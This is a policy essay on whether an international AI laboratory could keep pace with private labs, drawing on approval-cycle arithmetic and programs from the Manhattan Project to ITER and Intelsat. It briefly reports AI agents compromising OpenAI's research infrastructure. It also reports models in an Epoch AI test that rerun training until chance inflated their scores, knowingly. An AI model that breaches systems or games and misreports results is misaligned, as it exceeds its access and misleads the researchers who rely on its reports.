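### What ten days of approval would cost

Suppose, for illustration, that coding an experiment takes 10 days and running it takes another 10. A private lab completes a cycle in 20 days. If a joint laboratory needs 10 more days for approval, its cycle takes 30 days, or 1.5 times as long.

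If AI cuts the coding to one day for both, the company's cycle takes 11 days and the laboratory's takes 21, or 1.9 times as long. The laboratory's cycle is then a day longer than the company's was before AI did the coding. Over a year, the company completes 33 cycles and the laboratory 17.

The laboratory could reduce the delay by changing when it asks for approval.

| Approval | Cycle when coding takes 10 days | Cycle when coding takes 1 day |
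|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 11 days |
| Ten days, after the coding | 30 days | 21 days |
| Ten days, at the same time as the coding | 20 days | 20 days |
| Ten days, once for every five experiments | 22 days | 13 days |

Seeking approval while researchers write the code works well only as long as coding is slow. Once AI writes the code in a day, the researchers have nothing to do for the other nine days of a ten-day approval period. Approving experiments in groups of five works whether coding is slow or fast, but the approvers have to approve the later experiments before anyone knows what they will be, since they depend on the results of the earlier ones.

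Approval delays needn't leave the chips idle, as OpenAI's experience shows. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7 it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Chip use by models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2 percent in the following week, but OpenAI reports that other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

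A joint laboratory could likewise keep a stock of approved experiments to run while others awaited approval. That would keep its chips in use, but a researcher who needs one result to design the next experiment would still have to wait for it. Private labs also lose weeks to safety problems, as OpenAI did that summer, but OpenAI could at least decide for itself when to resume.

### Whether AI will make up for missing talent

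AI that writes code this quickly could also mean a laboratory needs fewer outstanding researchers. The companies disagree about how far this has gone, and Google has given two different accounts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The News International reported that by September, AI did most of the work on 91 percent of code changes, up from about 44 percent in April, but people still had to guide or contribute to around 88 percent of changes. The technology site Decrypt reported that Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organizational investment. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

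Both accounts could be true. The October report assessed research as a whole, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining a run of releases, most of which came later. AI may help a company turn one generation of models into several products without helping it reach the next generation sooner. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to sound impressive, so the report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

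Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to its models, according to its *When AI builds itself*. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the company's production code, and Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

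More code does not necessarily mean better research, so Epoch AI tested models' ability to do research directly. It gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

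Both models also reported misleading results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still did not match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. The test covers only one technique, and the models available in December are more capable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

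For now, AI replaces a lot of programming but much less scientific judgment. OpenAI's research staff use 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work, but high-level planning accounts for very little of the AI's output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

A laboratory with ample compute but few exceptional staff would benefit from this division of labor because it would need fewer good engineers. Its experts would matter more, since each would direct far more experiments and a bad choice of direction would waste more compute. Without enough experts to catch misleading results, the laboratory might also spend months building on an improvement that did not exist.

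Automation also moves spending from salaries to compute, which governments find easier to defend. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. If 2,000 staff used AI at these rates for 250 days a year, the annual cost would be between $300 million and $3.5 billion. The upper figure is more than it would cost to pay each of them $1.5 million a year.

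The need for human experts may shrink further before a joint laboratory is ready. By March 2028, OpenAI wants to have an automated researcher that can set its own research questions. A laboratory founded in 2027 would probably not reach the frontier before 2029, given how long earlier newcomers took. If OpenAI meets its target, the laboratory's shortage of top researchers could matter much less by then, and slow approvals would become a larger part of its disadvantage.

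That would help a competing laboratory only if its automated researchers were as good as those of the private labs. Private labs would have their newest models first and could refuse to let a rival use them for research, which would leave the rival with open-weight models. An exclusive laboratory that took over the companies' models would have the best automated researchers from the start and could use them to replace some of the people who refused to join.

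### Customers, rivals and duplicated work

Private labs also learn from the market, often within weeks. 商傳媒 reports that soon after Google released Neon on November 18, developers were spending more on Google's models than on OpenAI's through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent over the three months of the third quarter, but Mowshowitz considers that a slowdown and links it partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

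Rivals also put pressure on managers. After repeated delays to an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google reorganized its management in August, put Kavukcuoglu in charge of developing Gemini, and then released the four models. The reorganization may not have caused the faster releases, but a company can replace a manager quickly when a competitor pulls ahead. An exclusive laboratory would have no competitor to show that its director was doing badly, and its members might disagree on a replacement.

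The laboratory could still sell access to its models, which would provide complaints, examples of failures and evidence of what people find useful. But sales would be a weaker test of quality if customers had no alternative, because they would keep paying for a mediocre model. Forethought accepts that centralizing development could reduce innovation.

Advocates of a single laboratory can reply that competition wastes much work. Companies hide their failures from one another, so several may pay for the same unsuccessful experiment. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion a year on experiments, and 40 percent of each company's spending goes to experiments that the other two also run. A joint laboratory could run the shared experiments once and get the same results for $22 billion instead of $30 billion. With the full $30 billion, it could run about 36 percent more distinct experiments.

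Those extra experiments would make up for only part of the time lost to approvals. In the earlier example, ten days of approval cut cycles per year from 33 to 17. Running more experiments at once helps when researchers have many independent ideas to try, but not when each idea depends on the last result. Some duplication is also useful, because a second team may notice an error or succeed where the first gave up.

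An exclusive laboratory could preserve some of that benefit by giving two or three internal teams their own chips and letting them pursue different methods. The teams could share their failures, which rival companies rarely do. But they would have less reason to hurry than companies that can lose customers. The director would also have to resist merging the teams when money was tight.

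## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and the defense laboratories

People who think governments could build advanced AI quickly usually cite the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Both hired outstanding people and did something nobody had done before. But each answered to one government, so they are better evidence about public employers in general than about a laboratory that answers to many.

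### Cost and workforce

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars (roughly $33 billion today). Estimates for Apollo vary more. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, while the Congressional Research Service gives $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or about $145 billion today. The lower figure appears to leave out much of the overhead, and it is adjusted for general inflation instead of aerospace costs.

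*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that the bomb project grew from little more than theory to 125,310 workers in 22 months. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, and its contractors' workforce grew tenfold to 376,700 by 1965, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
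| From approval to result | January 1942 to July 1945 | May 1961 to July 1969 |
| Total cost in today's money | About $33 billion | About $145–309 billion |
| Peak year's cost as a share of the US economy | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 | About 410,000, including NASA's other programs |
| Share working for contractors | Nearly all | About nine tenths |

The same share of the American economy today would be roughly $125 billion a year, about five times the budget of a laboratory that spends $24 billion. A government that considers a project urgent enough can therefore pay for frontier AI. In absolute terms, though, AI already costs more than the bomb did. Anthropic now spends about as much on compute in ten months as the whole Manhattan Project cost.

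Most of the workforce was also very different from an AI laboratory's. The Manhattan Project hired about 610,000 people because so many left. Turnover averaged 20 percent a month among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and 6.6 percent a month among plant operators at Oak Ridge, equivalent to 79 percent of the staff every year. The project could survive this because it could train new operators quickly. An AI laboratory could not replace the team that trains its models that way, so the better comparison is Los Alamos, which had only two or three thousand people.

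### How Los Alamos found its scientists

General Groves had trouble staffing the bomb laboratory because the best physicists already had other war work and, as civilians, could choose their jobs. Several refused to work for the Army. Under a compromise described in Seidel's *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, the University of California would employ the scientists under contract until at least January 1944, and then they would become officers. The physicist Robert Bacher accepted, but handed in a resignation that would take effect if the Army took over, which it never did. Scientists trusted a university as an employer, even though the University of California's governing board did not know what the laboratory was for.

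Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. One whole group came from Princeton after Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley radiation laboratory, canceled the group's work on separating uranium in favor of his own method. The group's leader, Robert Wilson, later called it "a research team without a problem". Oppenheimer had more difficulty recruiting people whose projects were still running. The University of Illinois took until August to release Donald Kerst, whose new type of accelerator Los Alamos needed.

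Scientists did not have to take a large pay cut to work at Los Alamos. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* describes two pay rules. Some people were paid according to their degrees and experience. Others kept their previous salary, on a "no loss, no gain" basis, and academics in this group got a fifth more because they would work twelve months a year instead of ten. Raises practically stopped at $400 a month (about $7,500 in today's money), but few physicists could have earned much more elsewhere.

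A joint AI laboratory that followed the "no loss, no gain" rule would have to spend about $1.3 million a year on the average recruit from Anthropic. If it used the UN pay scale, it would be asking recruits to make a financial sacrifice that Oppenheimer never had to ask of his. His recruits gave up their freedom to travel and lived in poor housing, but kept most of their income.

The government could also staff Los Alamos with draftees, a source of labor that no AI laboratory is likely to have. The Army began sending drafted men with technical training in late 1943, when young scientists became scarce. By May 1945, 29 percent of these enlisted men had college degrees. The laboratory's working population doubled about every nine months.

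Los Alamos competed for staff mainly with other war projects, such as the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The same government funded them all, so it could close or shrink one to staff another. An exclusive AI laboratory would have a similar advantage, because a ban would leave many research teams without a problem to work on. A laboratory that competed with private labs would have to recruit people like Kerst, whose employers wanted to keep them.

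### Who could decide alone

Groves chose Oppenheimer as director although the project's senior scientists were unenthusiastic and Lawrence was reportedly appalled. The small committee that supervised Groves could not suggest anyone better, so he made the appointment within weeks. Atomic Archive notes that Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him, and that secrecy freed him from the usual peacetime politics. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to keep funding the project without knowing what it was.

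That freedom mattered because the early estimates were far too low. The first budget was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was fifteen times as much. A treaty body that asked its members for fifteen times the original budget would probably face an inquiry, and some members might leave.

Groves could also take materials from other users. Within days of taking charge in September 1942, he obtained the right to use the highest priority rating, which put an order ahead of nearly all others in the war economy. The Manhattan District's official history (1947) says the project's pace depended largely on such priorities.

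Los Alamos could change direction quickly too. In the summer of 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from the new reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned, because it would start reacting too early. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a method of crushing the plutonium with explosives, and no council had to vote on moving the staff. A uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb were ready less than eleven months later.

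Smaller decisions were often slow. Los Alamos operated for about a year before the authorities approved its pay policy, partly because the officer who could veto it worked in Los Angeles. A request for a pickup truck went to the laboratory's governing board. Purchasing rules meant to protect the laboratory's secrecy caused frustrating delays, according to Atomic Archive. People at EuroHPC would recognize many of these complaints, but unlike EuroHPC, the Manhattan Project had someone at Los Alamos or in Washington who could settle the few decisions on which the bomb depended.

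Apollo's leader was less insulated from politics. In a recollection published by NASA (2023), its administrator, James Webb, described his post as the single point of final decision, though he made every major decision with two colleagues. But he needed money from Congress every year and spent much of his time lobbying for it. He helped President Johnson win votes for the Civil Rights Act and got the administration's support for NASA in return. He also asked for more than the first estimates required, so that NASA could still finish Apollo if Congress cut its budget, as it did in the late 1960s.

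### Apollo's contractors

NASA could not match industry salaries for its own staff, and even during the Moon race it had to negotiate for each exception to the pay rules. Congress allowed it to fill some senior posts outside the normal civil-service rules, 260 at first and 425 by late 1961. When NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked for 750 the next year, the Bureau of the Budget refused. In 1964 Congress set the usual pay limit for these posts at $21,000 a year, about $220,000 today.

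NASA's main solution was to let companies do the hiring. It spent between 80 and 90 percent of its budget on contracts, and contractors employed about 84 percent of the scientists and engineers on its programs in 1965. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, and IBM supplied the rocket's instruments. These companies and more than 250 subcontractors provided millions of parts, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*.

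NASA kept enough experts of its own to judge its contractors' work. In 1966 it had one scientist or engineer for every 5.5 at its contractors. At that ratio, governments that contracted a private lab with 2,000 researchers would need about 360 of their own, and they would have to come from the same small pool as the lab's staff.

Contracting also suited aerospace better than it would suit AI. The government was the only customer for Moon rockets and bought most missiles and military aircraft, so a company that turned it down had few other buyers. Private AI labs sell to millions of businesses and individuals, so a government contract is only one of several ways to make money from their best people. NASA's use of contractors supports Forethought's plan to contract a company, but it is little evidence that a public laboratory could hire frontier researchers directly.

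### The weapons laboratories today

The United States kept the Los Alamos arrangement after the war. Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons, and Sandia engineers most of their nonnuclear parts. At all three laboratories, the government owns the site, sets the tasks and pays the bills, while a contractor runs the laboratory and employs the staff. Sandia's contractor is a subsidiary of Honeywell, and companies formed by universities and engineering firms run the other two.

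The staff are not civil servants, so the federal pay scale does not apply to them. The Lawrence Berkeley laboratory uses the same arrangement for unclassified science and aims to pay salaries that are competitive in its labor market and "within our ability to fund". The Department of Energy still has to approve the contractors' pay plans. Federal law also caps how much of one employee's pay a contractor can charge to the government, and the cap was around $670,000 in 2025. Agencies may make exceptions for scarce scientists and engineers. Without an exception, the laboratories could pay far more than the UN does but less than half of OpenAI's average stock award.

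A treaty could copy this arrangement and set a higher limit. But some contractors provide little more than administrative services. Seidel writes that the University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore "only nominally", supplying purchasing and personnel services while the government directed the work. Such a contractor would free a joint laboratory from the pay scale but would not give it a private lab's know-how or freedom to make decisions.

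The weapons laboratories do not appear to publish separate turnover figures for AI researchers, so it is unclear how well they hire and keep them. Their computing staff are strong. Livermore runs El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, about five years after the laboratory announced the contract. But the laboratories turned to OpenAI for a frontier model. In January 2025 the company announced an agreement to run one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at all three laboratories. This suggests that paying outside civil-service scales is not enough to put a public laboratory at the frontier, though nobody had given these laboratories the task or the budget to build a frontier model.

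The laboratories have another advantage in recruiting for their main work. No American company may design nuclear weapons independently, so a physicist who wants to do that has no other employer in the country. In this respect the laboratories are exclusive within the United States, and their success in weapons design is little evidence that an AI laboratory competing with private ones would succeed.

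### The British at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project came closest to being an international laboratory in its partnership with Britain. In 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb needed much less uranium than American scientists had supposed, which helped persuade them to speed up their work. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that autumn, but the British were ahead in some of the theory and responded coolly.

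By the end of 1942 the Americans were spending far more than the British and thought they had little left to learn from them. Some also suspected that Britain wanted the information for its postwar nuclear industry. In January 1943 the United States sharply restricted what it shared. Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation that August in the Quebec Agreement, which created a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members. The first British scientists reached Los Alamos in December.

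About twenty people joined the British mission. They worked in nearly every division of the laboratory, usually in existing groups rather than as a separate British team. James Tuck helped propose the shaped explosives, called lenses, that made implosion work. Geoffrey Taylor improved the theorists' physical understanding of how the explosion would behave. Scientists from two countries could evidently work together quickly under one director.

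The British government had almost no part in running the laboratory. But the Quebec Agreement required each country to get the other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else, and Britain gave it on July 4, 1945, twelve days before the first test. This veto caused no noticeable delay, but it covered a single decision during a war in which the allies agreed on their aims. A council that had to approve every model release would have many more chances to disagree.

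The partnership ended soon after the war. In 1944 Roosevelt privately promised Churchill that full cooperation would continue, but Congress did not know about the promise when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which prohibited sharing nuclear secrets. Britain then built its own bomb, with several Los Alamos veterans in leading roles, and tested it in October 1952.

A treaty approved by the US Senate would be harder to abandon than a private promise, but a later American law can still override a treaty in American courts. Other members of a US-based AI laboratory would therefore want some of their own people on the training teams from the start, as Britain had at Los Alamos. The British case also suggests that a partnership is most likely to break down when one member believes it is far enough ahead to do without the rest. Forethought's proposal has a similar imbalance, since the United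 States would have 52 percent of the votes and probably most of the chips and researchers.

### Which conditions an AI laboratory would share

The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program with federal energy research since the 1970s, which had a larger total budget but less success. It pointed to three differences: the bomb and the Moon landing answered a perceived threat, each had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce things private buyers wanted.

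The histories of Los Alamos and NASA add three conditions, on authority, materials and hiring. The table shows how far the main conditions would hold for the two types of AI laboratory.

| Condition | Competing laboratory | Exclusive laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| One government in charge | No, though one member could hold most of the votes | No, with the same exception |
| War or acute rivalry | Partly, through competition with companies and perhaps with China | Only if important countries stay outside |
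| Top priority for materials | Only if members put it ahead of their own companies | Largely, since a ban would free many chips |
| Fixed technical goal | No, because the frontier keeps moving | Possibly, if members agree on a test for success |
| No private employer bidding for the same people | No | Mostly, inside the member states |

A competing laboratory would not fully meet any of these conditions. The last is probably the most important for talent, and in that respect the laboratory would be very different from Los Alamos because of what private labs now pay. Its advocates would do better to cite public bodies that kept up with well-funded companies in the same field.

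The analogies support an exclusive laboratory more strongly, at least on hiring and hardware. The case is weakest on urgency, because a worldwide ban would remove the kind of rival that persuaded Congress to pay for Apollo. Members might then cut the budget or postpone difficult decisions. Supporters of MAGIC might not mind, since they want the work to proceed slowly.

A fixed goal would also be harder to set for AI than for either project. Everyone could see whether a bomb had exploded or an astronaut had come home from the Moon. Researchers do not agree on what would count as the proof of safety that MAGIC requires.

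### The crash programs people forget

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to how often such efforts work. Estimating the success rate also requires knowing how many similar efforts were made. The table lists other large government programs that tried to reach a difficult technical goal, usually under a deadline.

| Program | Aim | Result |
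|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion, US, 1946–61 | A nuclear-powered bomber | Canceled after about $1 billion; no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power |
| Polaris, US, 1956–60 | A missile that submarines could launch | On patrol years ahead of the first schedule |
| Soviet crewed lunar program, 1964–74 | A Moon landing before the Americans | All four launches of its rocket failed |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation, US, 1980–86 | Large-scale substitutes for oil | Closed as oil prices fell and political support faded |
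| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–92 | A new kind of computer for AI | Working prototypes but little lasting influence on the industry |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, US, 1983–93 | A shield against nuclear missiles | About $30 billion spent and no shield deployed |
| National Ignition Facility, Livermore, from 1997 | More energy from a fusion reaction than the lasers deliver | Succeeded in December 2022, ten years after its target |
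| Artemis, US, from 2017 | A return to the Moon, at one point by 2024 | No landing by late 2026 |
| Operation Warp Speed, US, 2020 | A Covid-19 vaccine within months | First authorization in December 2020 |

With the Manhattan Project and Apollo added, four of these eleven programs achieved their main goal reasonably quickly. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of crash programs, and a different list could easily give 20 or 70 percent, so this fraction does not estimate the true success rate. The famous cases alone prove only that a government can succeed under favorable conditions.

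Some of the failures had many of those conditions too. The Soviet Union had one government, a strong rival, a clear goal and no private employers bidding for its engineers. But it started later than the United States, spent less and divided the work between rival design bureaus. A laboratory could therefore meet most of the conditions in the earlier table and still fail through poor management or late funding.

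Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest match in subject. The government seconded researchers from the country's computer companies to a central institute, which built specialized machines for reasoning by formal logic. Ordinary processors improved so fast that the special hardware lost its advantage, and AI research moved in other directions. An AI laboratory with a fixed five-to-seven-year plan could make the same mistake, particularly if member governments had to renegotiate the plan before changing it.

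Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, expects NASA's Artemis program to cost roughly $105 billion up to its first landing, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. The Planetary Society argues that Apollo stayed on schedule partly because it had money when it needed it, and that most later NASA programs did not have this and ran late. NASA still answered to one government and had experienced engineers and large contractors throughout this period, so these advantages were not enough to keep its projects on time after the Moon race.

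Even the Manhattan Project was too late for its original purpose. Scientists had proposed the bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test.

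## Earlier joint projects of several governments

Four joint ventures are better evidence than Los Alamos or Apollo of how a laboratory works when several governments own it. They are the particle-physics laboratory CERN, the fusion reactor ITER, Europe's space rockets and the satellite network Intelsat. The rockets have two rows in the table because European governments failed with an organization called ELDO before succeeding with Ariane.

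| Project | Governments agreed | First working result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | July 1953 | Small accelerator, 1957; large accelerator, November 1959 | 4 and 6 years |
| ITER | November 2006 | First fusion reactions planned for 2035 | About 29 years |
| ELDO | 1962 | None; canceled in 1973 | Never |
| Ariane | 1973 | First launch, December 1979 | 6 years |
| Intelsat | August 1964 | First satellite, April 1965 | 8 months |

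### CERN

By the late 1940s European physicists needed accelerators that no single country in Europe would pay for. At a conference in Lausanne in December 1949, a French official read out a proposal for a joint laboratory from the Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi presented a similar idea to UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science division, then chose a group of physicists to work out what to build. They advised him as individuals instead of representing their governments, and they had a plan before any government received a formal invitation. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, calls this procedure "deliberately unorthodox".

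The physicists suggested starting with a provisional organization that would only make plans, on a budget of at most $250,000. Eleven governments signed the agreement in February 1952, and because the sum was so small, enough of them ratified it within three months for it to take effect. By the time twelve states signed the permanent convention in July 1953, CERN had a site, a staff of at least 70 and a seven-year budget estimate of 130 million Swiss francs. The convention took effect only in September 1954, nearly five years after the Lausanne conference. A joint AI laboratory could likewise use a cheap interim agreement to choose sites and designs while parliaments debated the treaty.

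CERN planned a small accelerator of a familiar type for early experiments and a large one to rival any in the world. In August 1952, three of its designers visited Brookhaven, an American government laboratory, and learned of a new way to focus particle beams with much smaller magnets. Within weeks, they redesigned the large machine to use it. CERN's 2019 slides on the machine's history give an October 1952 estimate of 60 million francs and five to six years, and a later cost of 100 million francs. Construction took about as long as planned, counting from October 1953, when the CERN Courier says the machine was approved. Two Brookhaven physicists, John and Hildred Blewett, came to help, and CERN's machine started several months before Brookhaven's own, according to the CERN Courier.

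The results took longer. CERN had few proposals for experiments and so little beam-steering equipment that staff borrowed some and used welding machines as power supplies. In 1961 they gave up an experiment on neutrinos, very light particles, because the beam was ten times too weak. Brookhaven discovered a second type of neutrino the next year. CERN's director, Victor Weisskopf, told his Council that it was no good "to be excellent and always late". An AI laboratory could likewise open a frontier cluster on time and then lack the experience to use it well.

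Physicists came to CERN for reasons other than money. One early employee told the CERN Courier that the pay was "not much" but that the experience was terrific. Kowarski, in *CERN's First Director-General, 1954-1955*, writes that some physicists interrupted their research because they wanted to help create something new and would be able to use the machines afterward. The founders also hoped to stop scientists from leaving for America, according to CERN's *Our History*. Openness was another attraction, since CERN's convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results. Edoardo Amaldi, who ran the provisional organization, had turned down a professorship in Chicago partly because of the secrecy there, according to a loosely sourced blog post by Konrad Seifert. An AI laboratory that kept its model weights secret could not offer that openness.

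CERN's members paid in cash, and its managers hired the staff and placed the contracts. Everyone agreed that it should have a single chief executive. The Council chose Felix Bloch, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, and promised him time for research, his own assistants and a deputy to run the organization. It expected Amaldi to be the deputy, but he had never confirmed that he would take the job. Bloch arrived in the autumn of 1954, found that the job was not the one he had accepted, and left a year later. Work continued smoothly during this period because the division heads were largely independent. Bloch's successor was Cornelis Bakker, who had been in charge of the small accelerator. A joint AI laboratory that hires a famous researcher as director may have the same trouble unless someone else has already agreed to do the administration.

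### ITER

The ITER reactor is meant to show that fusion can produce 500 megawatts of heat from 50 megawatts of heating power. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in November 2006. The EU pays nearly half of the construction cost, and the other six share the rest equally.

Members make most of their contributions in kind, as finished components. The agreement credits each component at a fixed value, and the member pays the actual cost of making it. Governments like this arrangement because the money and know-how stay at home and they don't pay for each other's overruns. The EU's agency for the project has signed more than 1,400 contracts with at least 3,000 European companies and laboratories since 2007, according to Fusion for Energy's *F4E Highlights 2025* (2026).

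ITER's director-general is responsible for a machine whose manufacturers answer to someone else. The reactor's vacuum vessel, for example, consists of nine 440-tonne steel wedges that have to fit together precisely. Europe was originally going to make seven and South Korea two, but South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Europe's last wedge arrived only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Some wedges had misshapen edges, and cooling pipes on other parts cracked, so workers had to remove a section installed in 2022. When a repair or design change affects several members' parts, the members also have to agree on who pays. In 2015 they gave a new director-general more authority and a reserve fund for such cases.

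ITER was originally due to produce a plasma, the hot gas in which fusion occurs, in 2018. In 2016 its members moved the date to 2025. In 2024 they dropped this initial plasma, which was to be a brief low-power test, and decided to finish more of the machine first, with fusion reactions to begin in 2035. Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports that the planned end of the project moved from 2042 to 2059.

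Costs have risen too. In 2010 the EU budgeted €6.6 billion for its share of construction, and auditors were already warning that this would probably rise (Research Professional News, *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase*, 2014). The estimate later reached €12 billion in 2008 prices (Agence Europe, *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*). In October 2025 the auditors put Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power*, 2026). These figures probably use different prices and cover different parts of the project, so the real increase is likely less than fourfold. NEI Magazine attributes the latest rise to faulty components, inflation and supply problems.

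ITER's assembly has recently gone better. Crews installed the sixth of nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early, and the seventh in November. The last two should be in place by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER's managers say the team has become faster with each section.

Members of an AI laboratory could also contribute in kind, with chips, buildings or seconded staff. Identical racks from one supplier would cause far less trouble than nine handmade steel wedges. The risk would be greater if each member supplied a data center with its own design, chips and contractor.

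### ELDO and Ariane

In 1962 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, with Australia as an associate, founded the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) to build a satellite launcher called Europa. Britain had just canceled its Blue Streak missile and offered it as the first stage. France built the second stage, West Germany the third, and Italy the test satellite. Each government hired its own companies. ELDO's secretariat in Paris was supposed to make the parts work together but had little power over the firms building them.

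Europa's British first stage, Blue Streak, flew well by itself from 1964. The French second stage failed on its first two flights. The German third stage exploded on its first flight in 1968 and failed to start on its second. In 1970 all three stages worked, but the cover protecting the satellite did not come off. The last rocket broke up in November 1971. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and its estimated cost, initially about £70 million, had more than doubled by 1966. The members canceled it in 1973.

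France then proposed a new rocket, later called Ariane. It offered to pay more than half the cost and to cover overruns beyond an agreed margin, on condition that its national space agency, CNES, ran the project. The new European Space Agency supervised it for the member states, and the French company Aérospatiale was in charge of assembling the rocket. The first Ariane flew successfully on December 24, 1979, and nine of the first model's eleven launches succeeded. Development appears to have cost at most about a fifth more than planned.

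Ariane still had to spread the work around. Under the rule of proportional return, which the European Space Agency applies to its programs, a country's companies should get contracts roughly in proportion to what their government pays. The agency tracks this with a return coefficient:

return coefficient = share of contracts ÷ share of contributions

A country that pays 10 percent of the budget and wins 8 percent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. The rule helps ministers defend the expense at home, but the manager sometimes has to choose a more expensive or less experienced supplier. A company that knows its country is owed work also has less reason to lower its price.

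Proportional return would be particularly awkward in AI. Suppose a laboratory spends $24 billion a year, the United States pays half, and 60 percent of the money goes to American companies for chips and computing. Even if the other members' companies won every remaining contract, they would get 40 percent of the work while their governments paid 50 percent of the budget, a coefficient of 0.8. To give them their full share, the laboratory would have to move another $2.4 billion a year to countries that make no equivalent chips.

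Ariane shows that a project can succeed despite this rule if one manager controls the design and the contracts. In ELDO, the member states divided the work first, and the rocket's design had to fit that division.

### Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the Intelsat satellite network to President Kennedy's search for a quick victory in the space race. Congress created a private company, Comsat, in August 1962 to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement that made Comsat the network's manager. The first satellite, Early Bird, was launched in April 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent in 1969.

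The eight months between the agreement and Early Bird's launch understate how long the project took, because Comsat had ordered the satellite before the agreement existed and NASA had already flown satellites of the same kind. Counting from 1962 is fairer and gives under three years to the first satellite and about seven to global coverage.

The founders planned to spend about $200 million under the interim agreement, as much as Comsat had raised from its own shareholders. Actual spending is hard to compare with that plan because the network kept growing. As a company, Comsat could set its own salaries, and it hired other firms to build the satellites. Members' companies received contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive, a much looser rule than the European one.

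The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5 percent of the votes, from other members. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice most decisions were unanimous. An AI laboratory could use a similar deadline to keep its council from holding up a training run indefinitely.

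In exchange for a quick interim agreement, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent one later, when its technical lead would be smaller. Those talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect only in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended Comsat's control after a transition. Forethought's draft treaty is also interim, and would last until five years after the arrival of AGI or until 2045, whichever came first.

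### What separated the fast projects from the slow

| Project | Lead manager | Contributions | Founding members | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
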